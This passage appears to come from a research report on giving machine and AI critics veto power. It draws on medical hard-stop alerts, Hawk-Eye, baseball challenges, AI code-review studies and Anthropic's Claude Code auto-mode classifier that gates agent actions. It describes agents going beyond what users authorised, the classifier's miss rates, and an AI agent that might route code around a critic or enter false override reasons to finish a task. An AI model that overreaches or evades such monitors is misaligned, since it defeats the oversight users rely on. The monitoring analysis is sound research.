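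People add the most when they know something the AI does not. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) found that people using an unreliable chatbot did better than the chatbot or people alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and concluded that participants had probably used their own knowledge on the questions they could answer and followed the chatbot on the rest. People's knowledge advantage shrinks as models learn more facts, but a code owner may still know things that nobody has written down, such as why the shop promised a customer an exception.

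The code owner's final say is also more useful on some verdicts than on others. The shop's critic flags 135 of 1,000 changes, and only 40 of these flags are correct. If she corrected and erred at the same rates as Recchia and colleagues' participants, she would overrule about 36 of the 95 false alarms and let through about 7 of the 40 faulty changes. Letting her override the critic would then be worthwhile unless a missed fault did more than about five times as much harm as a wrongful block.

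The critic passes the other 865 changes, of which 10 are faulty. At the same rates, she would catch about 4 of those faults and reject about 150 sound changes. In practice she would probably reject far fewer, since people tend to approve what a machine has passed, but she would then miss more faults. To improve accuracy while still catching 4 faults, she would have to reject fewer than 4 of the 855 sound changes. She is more likely to manage that if she rejects a change only when she can show the fault, for instance with a failing test.

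## Trials and natural experiments where machine checks could stop or reverse people

In most of the experiments on AI advice, people could ignore the machine, so researchers had to infer what a binding verdict would do. Hospitals and sports leagues have used machine checks that people could not simply ignore, and researchers have compared how people worked with and without them. These checks applied a fixed rule or measured where a ball went, and none used a language model. The results therefore show how people respond to a machine's authority, but not how authority changes what a critic reports.

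### Blocking a dangerous drug combination

Taking the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole with warfarin, a blood thinner, makes bleeding much more likely. *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (Strom, Schinnar and Aberra, 2010) reports a trial that randomised 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals. When clinicians ordered the combination, those in one group got a pop-up that blocked the order, and those in the other got the usual phone call from a pharmacist.

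HealthExec's *CPOE hard-stop alerts have limitations* describes two ways past the block. Clinicians could override it themselves by stating that the antibiotic was meant to prevent one particular type of pneumonia. For any other reason, they had to phone the pharmacist.

When the computer blocked the order, clinicians gave it up after 57.2% of alerts (111 of 194), compared with 13.5% under usual practice (20 of 148). The block prevented about 85 orders that clinicians would otherwise have repeated. But four patients in the blocked group had to wait for a drug they needed, and the ethics board ended the trial after six months. None of the four came to harm, according to Penn Medicine, which runs the hospitals. The board had originally objected to the trial because it thought the block was so obviously beneficial that withholding it from half the clinicians would be unethical.

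International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports that the delays lasted up to three days. Strom thought the prescribers had probably been distracted partway through and never phoned the pharmacist. David Bates, a physician who wrote an editorial on the trial, judged that going without the best antibiotic was riskier for these patients than the drug interaction.

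The trial's main measure could not detect this problem. It counted a response as desirable if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, so a clinician who meant to phone the pharmacist but forgot would count as a success. The measure also does not show how many of the 111 abandoned orders were mistakes. Some patients, including some with HIV, need both drugs, and Penn Medicine says that about 300 of its patients a year receive both. Measuring uptake under a veto has the same weakness in code review, because a sound change that its developer abandons looks the same as a faulty one.

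There was one known delay for about every 21 orders prevented. With only four cases in 194 alerts, the true rate of such delays could be anywhere from about 0.6% to 5%. Whether preventing 21 orders justifies one delay depends on how many of those orders would have caused serious bleeding, which can't be determined from the order counts.

### Alerts that only require a response

The same group also tested a weaker check on orders combining warfarin with common anti-inflammatory painkillers. In *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) randomised 1,963 clinicians, half to an ordinary commercial alert and half to one they had to answer before continuing. Clinicians dropped the order after 28% of the ordinary alerts and 25% of those requiring an answer. The true effect could plausibly range from roughly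 8 percentage points fewer inappropriate orders to 13 more, but requiring an answer clearly fell far short of the block's effect.

The two trials involved different drugs and different control groups, so the comparison between them is not randomised. Still, it suggests that requiring developers to answer a comment may change little, while a block may change a lot. Answering an alert takes one click, and clinicians already dismiss most alerts. Phoning a pharmacist takes long enough that a clinician has to decide whether the order is worth the trouble.

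A wider review supports the difference, though it includes few direct comparisons. Powers and colleagues (2018) reviewed 32 articles on hard stops, according to TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*. Four studies compared hard stops with soft stops, which users could pass by entering a reason, and hard stops worked better in three of them. In the fourth, both kinds of alert improved the renewal of orders to restrain patients, with no difference between them. None of the studies compared how often the two kinds of alert led to patient harm.

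Ten of the studies reported users' experiences. In three of them, users responded poorly to hard stops and found ways around them. One hospital would not let doctors finish a note template until they recorded the purpose of a patient's chemotherapy. They recorded it no more often than before, and some said they had stopped using the template. In another study, users seemed to enter false data to stay below the threshold that triggered the block. Doctors who had to complete a pain assessment often chose the fastest way to finish it, even when this produced contradictory records. A block can therefore make the information used in later decisions, including the critic's own decisions, less reliable.

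In studies where users accepted hard stops, researchers credited user involvement in the design and quick responses to complaints. In one study, they thought the low number of alerts had helped. ISMP's medication safety guidance, *A hard look at hard stops and workarounds* (2023), likewise recommends involving physicians and pharmacists in decisions about hard stops to reduce workarounds.

Some blocks appear to do little harm. The bacterium *C. difficile* causes diarrhoea, but *Role of diagnostic stewardship in reducing healthcare-facility–onset Clostridioides difficile infections* reports that it accounts for only 10% to 20% of diarrhoea cases among comparable hospital patients. The usual test cannot distinguish infection from harmless carriage, so unnecessary tests lead to unnecessary treatment. A hard stop reduced such testing and the recorded infection rate, with no reported harm from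 delayed tests. The cost condition for a veto would predict this result, since many of the blocked orders were unnecessary and a wrongful block only postponed a test.

### Tennis officials and Hawk-Eye

In tennis, the machine reverses a decision after a person has made it. Hawk-Eye is a camera system that reconstructs where a ball landed, with an average error of 3.6 mm. From 2006, professional players at many tournaments could challenge an official's call, and a screen in the stadium would show Hawk-Eye's result. If that result differed from the official's call, it replaced the call. Players had two or three challenges per set and lost one only if the official had been right.

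*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2026) compares 109 men's tennis matches without Hawk-Eye challenges to 589 with them. Hawk-Eye recorded where the balls landed in both sets, so the researchers could check every call, including unchallenged ones, against the same standard.

Once players could challenge calls, officials called more of the closest balls "in". Among balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, the rate of mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. Among balls up to 20 mm inside the line, the rate of mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points. Each of these changes could be due to chance, but the change in the error rate outside the line differed from the change within 40 mm inside it by 14.5 points, which probably was not due to chance (p = 0.034). The direction of the shift is more certain than its size, because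 this difference was 10.2 points, and could again be due to chance, when Almog and colleagues compared only tournaments they had observed under both systems.

The likely reason is that reversing an "out" call causes officials more trouble than reversing an "in" call. If an official calls a ball in during a rally and Hawk-Eye shows it was out, the challenger wins the point. A mistaken "out" call stops the rally, and the players can't resume it from where they were. The chair umpire has to judge whether the player could have returned the ball, and then award the point or order a replay. Either decision can start another argument, which officials can avoid by calling doubtful balls in.

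Officials were not simply trying to be overruled less often. That aim would have given them a reason to call more balls out, because challenges corrected 33.8% of mistaken "in" calls close to the line but only 21.6% of mistaken "out" calls. Their behaviour within matches also fits the explanation based on the consequences of a reversal. After a reversal, officials tended to avoid repeating the same kind of mistake, and they adjusted more when the mistake was an "out" call. But Almog and colleagues could not rule out other causes, such as learning from the corrections, because the challenges changed several things at once.

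Almog and colleagues found no sign overall that officials became careless because they knew Hawk-Eye would catch their mistakes. Within 100 mm of the line, the rate of mistaken calls fell by 1.1 percentage points, which could be due to chance. But for the closest serves, the rate rose by 7.3 points from about 32%.

### How changed behaviour alters the value of a check

A tournament could have predicted Hawk-Eye's benefit by applying its corrections to old matches and assuming that officials would keep making the same calls. The table compares that prediction with what happened, using Almog and colleagues' unadjusted figures for calls within 100 mm of the line.

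| Mistakes per 100 close calls | Mistaken "in" | Mistaken "out" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without challenges | 5.6 | 8.3 | 13.9 |
| Predicted to remain after corrections, if officials did not change | 3.7 | 6.5 | 10.2 |
| Officials' first calls, with challenges | 6.2 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| Remaining after corrections | 4.1 | 4.9 | 9.0 |

Total mistakes fell by 4.9 per 100 calls instead of the predicted 3.7. If all mistakes are equally harmful and reversals have no downside, the system's benefit was about 32% larger than predicted. But more mistaken "in" calls remained than predicted. If one of these does more than about four times as much harm as a mistaken "out" call, the prediction overstates the system's benefit.

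Almog and colleagues illustrate this with Hawk-Eye priced at $50,000 a week for one court, or $80 per close call. If a mistaken "in" call costs ten times as much as a mistaken "out" call, the prediction implies that Hawk-Eye pays for itself once a mistaken "out" call costs $386. With the officials' actual behaviour, that threshold rises to $435. A tournament that valued a mistaken "out" call at $400 would buy the system based on the prediction and lose money.

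The online shop faces the same problem if it tests its critic on last quarter's changes before letting it block new ones. Suppose a block on payment code leads to a meeting with the security team, while a block on a confusing error message needs only a one-line fix. Developers then have a reason to put a doubtful feature where it will avoid the meeting, even if the code is less safe there. Tests on old changes cannot reveal this, because developers wrote those changes before the critic could block anything.

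### Baseball's challenge system

In a second case, baseball umpires became more reluctant to make the call they had previously made too often. When a batter lets a pitch go by, the umpire calls a strike if it passed through the strike zone, an area above home plate, and a ball if it did not. In 2026, Major League Baseball began letting the batter, pitcher or catcher challenge these calls, and a camera system makes the final decision. Each team starts with two challenges and keeps any that succeed.

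Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) analysed 8,447 challenges, 53.6% of which overturned the call, and about 4.1 million pitches since 2015 in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*. They distinguished where umpires draw the line between balls and strikes from how consistently they apply it. In 2026, the zone in which umpires called strikes shrank towards the automated zone by more than earlier trends predicted, but consistency improved no faster than before.

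The smaller zone mostly reduced mistaken strikes. For the most common type of fastball, umpires called strikes on 25.0% of pitches just outside the zone, down from an average of 41.9% in earlier seasons. They still called balls on about 15% of pitches just inside it. For changeups, a slower pitch, mistaken strikes fell from 40.8% to 20.2%, but mistaken balls rose from 13.3% to 18.1%.

The league also redefined the strike zone in 2026. Lee and colleagues measured every season against the same zone, but that cannot show whether umpires changed because players could challenge them or because the definition had changed. Their analysis of individual challenges is more informative. After the system changed a ball to a strike, umpires called more strikes near the same edge of the zone for the rest of the game. The effect was no longer detectable at the start of the umpires' next game, although a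 small one could have remained. Almog and colleagues cite Michopoulos and colleagues (2026), who found that uneven pressure from challenges can shift umpires' calls within a game.

A reversal therefore seems to work more as a short-lived reminder than as training. If a critic's blocks affect developers the same way, developers might check ownership carefully for the rest of the day and then return to their old habits, so the shop would have to keep the block even after a few good weeks.

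### Who decides when the machine rules

In both sports, the machine's verdict is binding only if a player asks for it. *Inside Baseball* (2026) reports that in a 2024 survey, players, managers and fans strongly preferred this challenge system to full automation. Among fans, 47% chose challenges, 30% human umpires and 23% full automation. This fits the finding that people accept an algorithm more readily if they keep some control over it.

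The limit on challenges leaves some mistakes uncorrected. *Challenge or Pass?* (2026) describes a first inning in which the batter Starling Marte took a called third strike with two teammates on base. Pitch tracking placed the ball outside the zone, so a challenge would have earned him a walk. His team had both challenges left, but he did not challenge, and the inning ended. A player should challenge if the chance of success times the gain exceeds the chance of failure times the value of keeping the challenge. If Marte thought he had a 40% chance of being right, he should have challenged only if the walk was worth more than one and a half times as much as the challenge he might lose.

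A team could ration overrides in a similar way. Each developer might get two a month, not counting any that a later audit supports. This would discourage careless overrides, but developers might save them for important changes and accept mistaken blocks on small ones.

An unreliable critic can also be much more useful if a person has to raise a doubt first. When the shop's critic judges every change, only 30% of its flags are right. Suppose its verdict were binding only on changes that a colleague had questioned, and half of those were faulty. If it still flagged 80% of the faulty changes and 10% of the sound ones, 89% of its blocks would be right. But the questioned changes might be harder to judge, and the critic could not stop faults that nobody had noticed. In tennis, about two thirds of mistaken "in" calls near the line and more than three quarters of mistaken "out" calls went uncorrected.

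### Bail recommendations that give judges cover

Advice can also change how much blame a person faces, even when it cannot block that person's decision. When a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, an algorithm may recommend a lenient or strict decision, which the judge is free to reject. According to Almog and colleagues, Albright (2026) found that lenient recommendations affected judges' decisions even when the information about the defendant's risk was unchanged. This is consistent with "reputational cover", meaning that a judge who follows the algorithm can share the blame with it if the defendant later commits a crime.

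This could happen even if the judges did not trust the algorithm more than their own judgment. The effect therefore differs from automation bias, and training people to check a machine's output more carefully might not remove it. It also mainly affects mistakes that other people can see. A crime by a released defendant may reach the newspapers, but nobody can observe that a detained defendant would have stayed out of trouble.

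The shop's code owner is in a similar position. Customers will notice if she merges a fault, but not if she rejects a sound feature. If a change that the critic passed goes wrong, she can point to its verdict. If the critic flagged the change, the record shows that she merged it despite a warning. She may therefore reject flagged changes that she believes are sound, even though the critic is formally only advisory.

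### Effects of a critic that raises more false alarms

Hawk-Eye is almost always right. Almog and colleagues caution that people may respond differently to a less reliable system, because they can dispute its verdicts or blame it for a reversal. AI critics are less reliable than Hawk-Eye, which matters more for some of the effects than for others.

Delays would probably get worse. If the shop's critic doubled its false-alarm rate to 20%, it would block 190 sound changes a quarter instead of 95 and catch no more faults. Distracted developers would also have more chances to forget a blocked change. Most late features do little harm, but the critic might also delay an urgent security fix. The Philadelphia hospitals now have a pharmacist phone the prescriber, so the prescriber no longer has to remember to call. The shop could likewise alert the code owner whenever a change has been blocked for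 more than an hour.

False alarms would also give developers more reason to avoid the critic. TechTarget reports that 6% to 8% of orders in hospital systems trigger an alert, and that clinicians dismiss up to 95% of alerts immediately. The shop's critic flags 13.5% of changes. If each flag blocked the change, developers might move code into folders that the critic does not examine or enter a false reason for an override. An AI agent could do the same just to finish its task.

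The shift in errors is harder to predict. Tennis officials who adjusted after a reversal were almost always responding to a real mistake, but 70% of the shop critic's flags are wrong. A developer who changed her habits after every block would more often be adapting to the critic's errors than correcting her own. If the false alarms followed a pattern, she could learn to avoid certain phrases or structures without making her code any safer.

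How well a critic protects people from blame depends less on its accuracy, because it only has to give them a reasonable excuse. Its passes are a better excuse than its flags, since 855 of the 865 changes it passes (98.8%) are sound. "The critic passed it" may therefore seem a strong defence for merging a change that nobody read, although 95% of changes were sound before the critic examined any.

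## Records and surveys of AI reviewers at work in software

An AI critic has to judge whether a piece of work is sound, whereas hospital alerts and ball-tracking cameras apply fixed rules or measurements. Software teams now use AI critics on a large scale, and public code-hosting sites record what the critics wrote and what developers did next. Most of these critics only comment, so the records mainly show how often people act on advice they can ignore. Some newer critics have binding authority over what a coding agent may do on its user's computer.

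### Most critics only comment

Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, examined 3,109 pull requests from open-source projects that use coding agents. AI critics were the only reviewers of 281 of them. On those 281, the critics left comments but never approved a change or formally requested revisions, which can block a merge on GitHub.

Vendors have since let customers give AI reviewers more authority. An administrator can now let Copilot give approvals that count, and a team can write a script that blocks changes based on findings from Anthropic's review service. Readers cannot tell from the public comments which teams have done so.

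Developers merged 45.2% of the changes that only AI critics had reviewed, compared with 68.4% of those that only people had reviewed. Chowdhury and colleagues partly blame noise in the critics' comments. In 60% of the AI-reviewed changes that developers closed without merging, at most three in ten comments raised an important problem, judging by keywords. But the paper gives no such figure for merged changes, so the comments there may have been just as noisy. The gap could also arise without any influence from the critics, since maintainers have no reason to review a change that doesn't interest them, and such a change would be left unmerged with only AI reviews.

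### How often developers act on AI comments

Three large studies measured how often developers act on AI critics' comments. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) analysed 54,713 comments by Copilot, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex in 341 repositories (each holding one project's code). *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) compared AI critics with human reviewers in 278,790 review conversations from 300 projects. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) studied older critics, mostly based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, that teams had added to GitHub's automation system.

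| Study | What counted as uptake | AI critics | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cynthia and colleagues | Someone marked the comment as resolved | 54.8% (Codex), 67.2% (Cursor), 72.9% (Copilot) | – |
| Zhong and colleagues, suggested code only | The merged code was closer to the suggestion than to the original | 16.6% | 56.5% |
| Zhong and colleagues, all comments on code written by people | A related change followed without further discussion between people and AI, and stayed in the merged code | 24.5% | 47.6% |
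| Sun and colleagues | Later changes dealt with at least one point in the comment | 0.9% to 19.2%, depending on the tool | 60.0% |

The rates differ so much mainly because the studies counted different things. Marking a comment as resolved takes one click and requires no change to the code. Some repositories also block merging until every comment is resolved, so developers there have to mark even the comments they reject as resolved. Zhong and colleagues' test for suggested code is much stricter, and it doesn't count cases where a developer fixed the same problem in her own way. Companies reporting 73% and 17% uptake could therefore have equally useful critics.

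A code change also does not prove that the comment behind it was right. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026), an engineer describes AI comments that make no sense but look plausible, so people follow them and introduce problems. Such changes count as uptake in every row of the table.

The gap between AI critics and human reviewers is also hard to interpret. Developers may act on a human reviewer's comments partly because she can often withhold an approval that the change needs. Developers' familiarity with each tool and differences between projects could matter too.

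Part of the gap comes from the comments themselves. In Sun and colleagues' data, 40% of the comments from the most widely used tool made no suggestion or only a very general one. But even among comments with a specific suggestion, developers acted on about 75% of those from people and 25% of those from the most successful AI tool. A specific suggestion can still be wrong, so the remaining gap could reflect bad advice, unfair neglect of good advice, or the human reviewers' greater authority.

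### Wrong comments and correct ones that developers left

A veto matters only when developers would have ignored the critic, so its value depends on how many of the ignored comments were right. To learn why developers did not act on comments, Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of comments that nobody had marked as resolved, and Zhong and colleagues read 383 discussions of AI code suggestions that developers had not adopted. The table sorts their detailed categories of reasons into five groups.

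| Developer's response | Unresolved comments (Cynthia and colleagues) | Unadopted code suggestions (Zhong and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| The comment was wrong, unnecessary or of little value | 19% | 45% |
| The code was deliberate, or the developer preferred it | 24% | 10% |
| The developer accepted the comment, fixed the problem another way or claimed to have fixed it | 24% | 35% |
| The developer postponed the change or accepted the flaw as a trade-off | 9% | 9% |
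| The developer disputed or delegated it, wanted more discussion or gave an unclear answer | 23% | 1% |

Many of the comments that seem to have been ignored were useful. In a quarter to a third of the cases, developers said they had accepted the comment or dealt with the problem. In others, the critic lacked knowledge of the project. For example, one critic warned that an alert took too long to disappear, and the developer replied that it was supposed to stay until the next page load.

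Developers knowingly left a problem in place or postponed an improvement in only about 9% of cases. For each of these, there were between 4.6 and 6.5 cases in which they thought the comment was wrong or unimportant, or that their code was deliberate. If these developers judged correctly, blocking the change in all these cases would be worthwhile only if leaving one of the acknowledged problems did roughly five to six times as much harm as a wrongful block. Many of the acknowledged problems were minor, so a critic that blocks on everything it notices is unlikely to meet that condition.

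However, these replies cover a small share of the AI critics' comments. In Cynthia and colleagues' data, developers and others replied to 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments, or 7%. In Zhong and colleagues' data, about 86% of the conversations that an AI critic started ended with its first comment. A developer who merges a change without reading a correct warning leaves no explanation, so no one can tell from the records how often this happens. To find out, a team would need engineers to judge whether the comments in a random sample of the unanswered ones were right.

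### What makes developers heed a comment

Developers are more likely to act on a comment that includes the code for a fix. Cynthia and colleagues found that developers accepted 75.5% of comments with code they could apply directly and 64.6% of the others. In Sun and colleagues' data, uptake rose from 4.2% for comments without code to 23.2% for those that were mostly code. Developers also acted more often on comments attached to particular lines than on comments about a whole file. Both kinds of comment leave the developer less work to do, which may matter as much as the evidence the comment provides.

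One of the older tools could review every change automatically or only those that a developer had labelled for review. Developers acted on 12.8% of its specific suggestions when they had asked for the review and 6.8% when they had not. The difference suggests that a critic that comments on everything gets less attention. It doesn't prove that asking for a review makes the same comment more persuasive, because people who ask presumably want advice.

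Experience seems to reduce uptake. Developers with at most 30 earlier contributions to a project took up 16.1% of specific AI suggestions, compared with 3.3% for those with more than about 1,000. The experienced developers may have made fewer mistakes for the critic to find, or they may have trusted their own judgment more, as professional forecasters do in experiments with algorithms. Cynthia and colleagues report that each project's most active developers resolved most of the comments. This is compatible with lower uptake among experienced developers, because the figure is a share of all resolved comments and the most active developers probably receive far more comments.

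A comment's length, clarity, relevance, type of explanation and inclusion of code together poorly predict whether developers will accept it. Cynthia and colleagues built a statistical model from these features. Given one accepted and one rejected comment, the model would rank the accepted one higher only 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Better writing may therefore increase acceptance less than better knowledge of the project.

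### What developers report

Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at one large software company in July and August 2026. Three of the four authors work at Microsoft. Only 9% of recipients answered the survey, and some did not finish it, so the results may overrepresent developers with strong views on code review.

Of the respondents at the company, 93% had seen an automated AI critic comment on changes they reviewed, and 82% had used AI in their own reviews. Seventy-eight percent said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 4% said it had made them worse. But respondents also reported frequent problems, and the table shows the share who met each one at least half the time.

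| Problem | Developers who met it at least half the time |
|---|---|
| The AI missed important problems | 54% |
| Its comments were too long or complicated | 53% |
| They worried that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI | 46% |
| The author did not engage with the AI's comments | 45% |
| Its comments were inaccurate | 35% |

The worry about over-relying on AI resembles the automation bias found in experiments. Developers had found ways to reduce most of the common problems, for example by giving the critic instructions about a particular project, but they reported no strategy that helped with over-reliance.

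Respondents who used AI for reviewing reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the number of changes than those who did not, probably because heavy workloads lead people to use AI. This is a general problem with comparing teams or people by the tools they use, since those who choose a tool often differ from the rest before they adopt it.

Reviewers also described pressure to approve quickly. Among those who could compare their work with the time before AI-assisted coding, 47% said it was now more common for them to review less thoroughly than they wanted, while 19% said it was less common. Almost half said authors were more often unable to explain their own changes. One interviewee said of colleagues that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Giving an AI critic a veto would not relieve this pressure if people then treated its approval as another reason to skip their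 own check.

The most popular remedy was for the author or an AI tool to review the change before it reaches a human reviewer. One engineering manager asks everyone on the team to run a shared AI critic before submitting a change. Developers can then correct obvious faults before colleagues see them, and reviewers can spend their time on whether the change is a good idea. In the survey, 71% said their reviews had already shifted towards such higher-level questions.

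### Human reviewers comment less on each line

The value of an advisory critic depends on how carefully people review the code themselves. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) examined merged changes in more than 2,000 public repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. By June 2026, human reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on all changes in early 2024. Comments also fell on changes with no detected AI use, to 46% of the same baseline.

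Reviewers may be as diligent as before. Over the same period, regular contributors increased the amount of code they submitted by a median of 183%, to about 2.8 times as much. Multiplying this by the two comment rates gives between 1.0 and 1.3 times as many comments per contributor as before. This estimate is rough because the comment rates and the growth in code cover different groups of changes, but it suggests that reviewers are spreading a similar amount of attention over nearly three times as much code. Some of the lost comments may also have been about small faults that AI critics now catch first.

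The share of changes that get any human review has held up better. Bodkin and colleagues found that it stayed near 80% for changes with no detected AI use. It was typically about 8 percentage points lower for AI-assisted changes, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. But another person reviewed less than 30% of changes from accounts that submit them in bulk.

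In another set of public projects, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that the share of AI agents' merged changes with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, close to the rate for changes written by people. However, for 40.1% of the agents' changes, the only reviewer was the developer who had set the agent to work. Agarwal and colleagues point out that agents' changes receive more independent review than people's if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

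These findings are compatible because a human can review a change and say little about it. A company that tracks only whether somebody approved each change would miss the decline in comments. The number of comments is also an imperfect measure of attention, since a reviewer can study a change closely and find nothing to say.

### An AI check on what an agent may do

Claude Code used to ask its user's permission before running a command or changing a file, unless the user had chosen otherwise. In auto mode, a critic, which Anthropic calls a classifier, makes most of these decisions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that routine actions such as reading files go ahead immediately. The critic judges riskier actions by comparing what the agent is about to do with what the user asked for. It does not read the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to get an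 action approved.

The critic works in two stages. A fast first stage approves most actions and passes anything doubtful to a slower stage that reasons before deciding. If the critic blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the user takes over the decisions. In one case inside Anthropic, somebody asked for permission to read billing data, and the critic stopped the agent when it tried to set up full administrative control instead.

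The agent takes the developer's role, and the critic's verdict is binding on it. The user can usually approve a blocked action. For the most serious actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The critic can also allow actions that no person has seen, so its misses matter as much as its wrongful blocks.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that new sessions on most individual and team plans would start in auto mode. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a later version made it the starting mode on every plan. Anthropic mainly argued that people had largely stopped checking. Users approved 97% of permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks switched off altogether.

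A high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness, because most of the commands were probably safe. But the same users rejected 39% of Claude's proposed plans, so they did disagree when they had something substantial to judge. Developers interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described clicking through familiar requests, and sometimes skipping the check under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved all actions in advance. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files, so the user could not make an informed decision.

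### Testers and the critic face the same commands

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on a coding task in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. At one point, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of an ordinary permission request, though approving it did no harm. The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the critic stopped 937 (89%).

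| | Critic stopped the command | Critic allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The table is calculated from totals that Anthropic published. Testers stopped only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the critic missed, so having them check whatever it allowed would have added little. Together, the testers and the critic would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, barely more than the critic alone. Testers also became less careful as they worked, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A person who saw only the few actions that the critic doubted might do much better, but the experiment did not test this.

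The testers had less to lose than most users because they were not working on their own projects, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. The 13.6% figure may therefore underestimate how often developers would stop a command that threatened their own company's database. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the critic wrongly blocked commands in this experiment, where a critic that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

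Records from real sessions show a similar pattern. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But an AI model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode. People who approve actions manually may also be doing riskier work, since Anthropic recommends personal review for high-stakes changes. The flagged sessions are not a random sample, so the percentages do not show how often harm occurs overall.

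### Why the critic's error rates differ

Anthropic's tests of the critic produced miss rates between 5.7% and 17%.

| What the critic had to stop | Dangerous actions tested | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Invented attempts to send data outside the company | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Attacks designed to find its weaknesses, after Anthropic had strengthened it | not given | 7% |
| Clearly dangerous commands from the experiment with testers | 1,053 | 11% |
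| Real actions in which an agent went further than the user wanted | 52 | 17% |

The real cases are the most relevant to everyday use, but there are only 52 of them, so the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Their results also come from an earlier version of the critic, so the table doesn't show whether real cases are harder for the current one. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the critic had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat a general request to tidy up some work as permission to delete part of it.

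That weakness matters most when a request is ambiguous. Suppose an engineer at the online shop tells the agent to clear out the old test orders, and some of them belong to a colleague. Deleting test orders is an ordinary action, unlike the testers' clearly dangerous commands, so the critic has to work out which orders the engineer meant.

AmPermBench, an independent stress test by Ji and colleagues, focuses on deliberately ambiguous requests. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports that automated permission systems missed some of the actions that went too far on such requests. The test has 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs, restarting services and cleaning up files. Each task specifies what the agent may touch, so researchers can check whether it went further.

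*Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) repeated the tasks with Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. Its comparison used 143 actions that went beyond the limits of the request and 217 that did not, a rate of about 40%. The rate is presumably much lower in ordinary work, where most requests are clearer. The stress test is therefore a poor guide to how often harm occurs, but it is useful for testing whether a critic can recognise the limits of a request. As the paper's title indicates, critics did better when they had an explicit statement of what the user had authorised. The shop might get such a statement by having the agent list the orders it plans to delete and ask the engineer to confirm the list.

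Anthropic accepts some misses from the critic to keep false alarms low. In tests on 10,000 real actions by its employees, the full check wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. The fast first stage alone would have missed only 6.6% of the 52 real cases that should have been blocked, but it would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions.

Suppose an agent attempts 10,000 actions, of which 20 are dangerous. The full check would stop about 17 of the 20 and wrongly block 40 other actions. The first stage alone would stop about 19 but wrongly block roughly 850. After a wrongful block, the agent usually only has to try again, but the user has to step in after twenty blocks in a session. Wrongful blocks alone would reach that limit after about 5,000 actions with the full check, and after only about 235 with the first stage. A stricter critic could therefore bring back requests so constant that people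 stopped reading them.

### AI gates on merging

Deciding whether to merge code is harder than auto mode's task, because the critic must judge whether the code is correct and worth having. That depends on knowledge of the project that the reviewing critics often lacked. Some companies nevertheless let AI decide. Cloudflare's critic can block a change unless a developer uses the emergency override. Newman and colleagues also mention a mid-sized company that told its staff to double their output with AI. The number of changes to review rose, and AI review largely replaced human review.

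Newman and colleagues also report that OpenAI and the software company StrongDM have built "factories" in which agents develop software with little or no human involvement. StrongDM tells its agents that people must not review the code. By contrast, guidelines from OWASP, a software security foundation, and Debian, which maintains an operating system, require human review of every change.

The boundary between advice and authority appears to be shifting at Anthropic. Bodkin and colleagues cite Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, who describes how companies adopt AI in stages. He places Anthropic at a stage where automatic reviews and limits on what agents receive serve as safeguards, and people step in only for exceptions. At the next stage, most agents would start work on instructions from Claude.

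These accounts describe how companies work but do not give the hit and false-alarm rates needed to judge their gates. Merge records alone could not supply those rates, because a blocked change never runs, so no one learns whether it would have failed. A company could measure both rates by letting its critic record verdicts for a few months without blocking anything. Engineers could then examine a random sample of changes in depth, including ones the critic had passed, without seeing its verdicts. This would show how accurate the critic is on current work, though developers might write different code once it could block their changes.

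## Trials and reforms in scientific peer review

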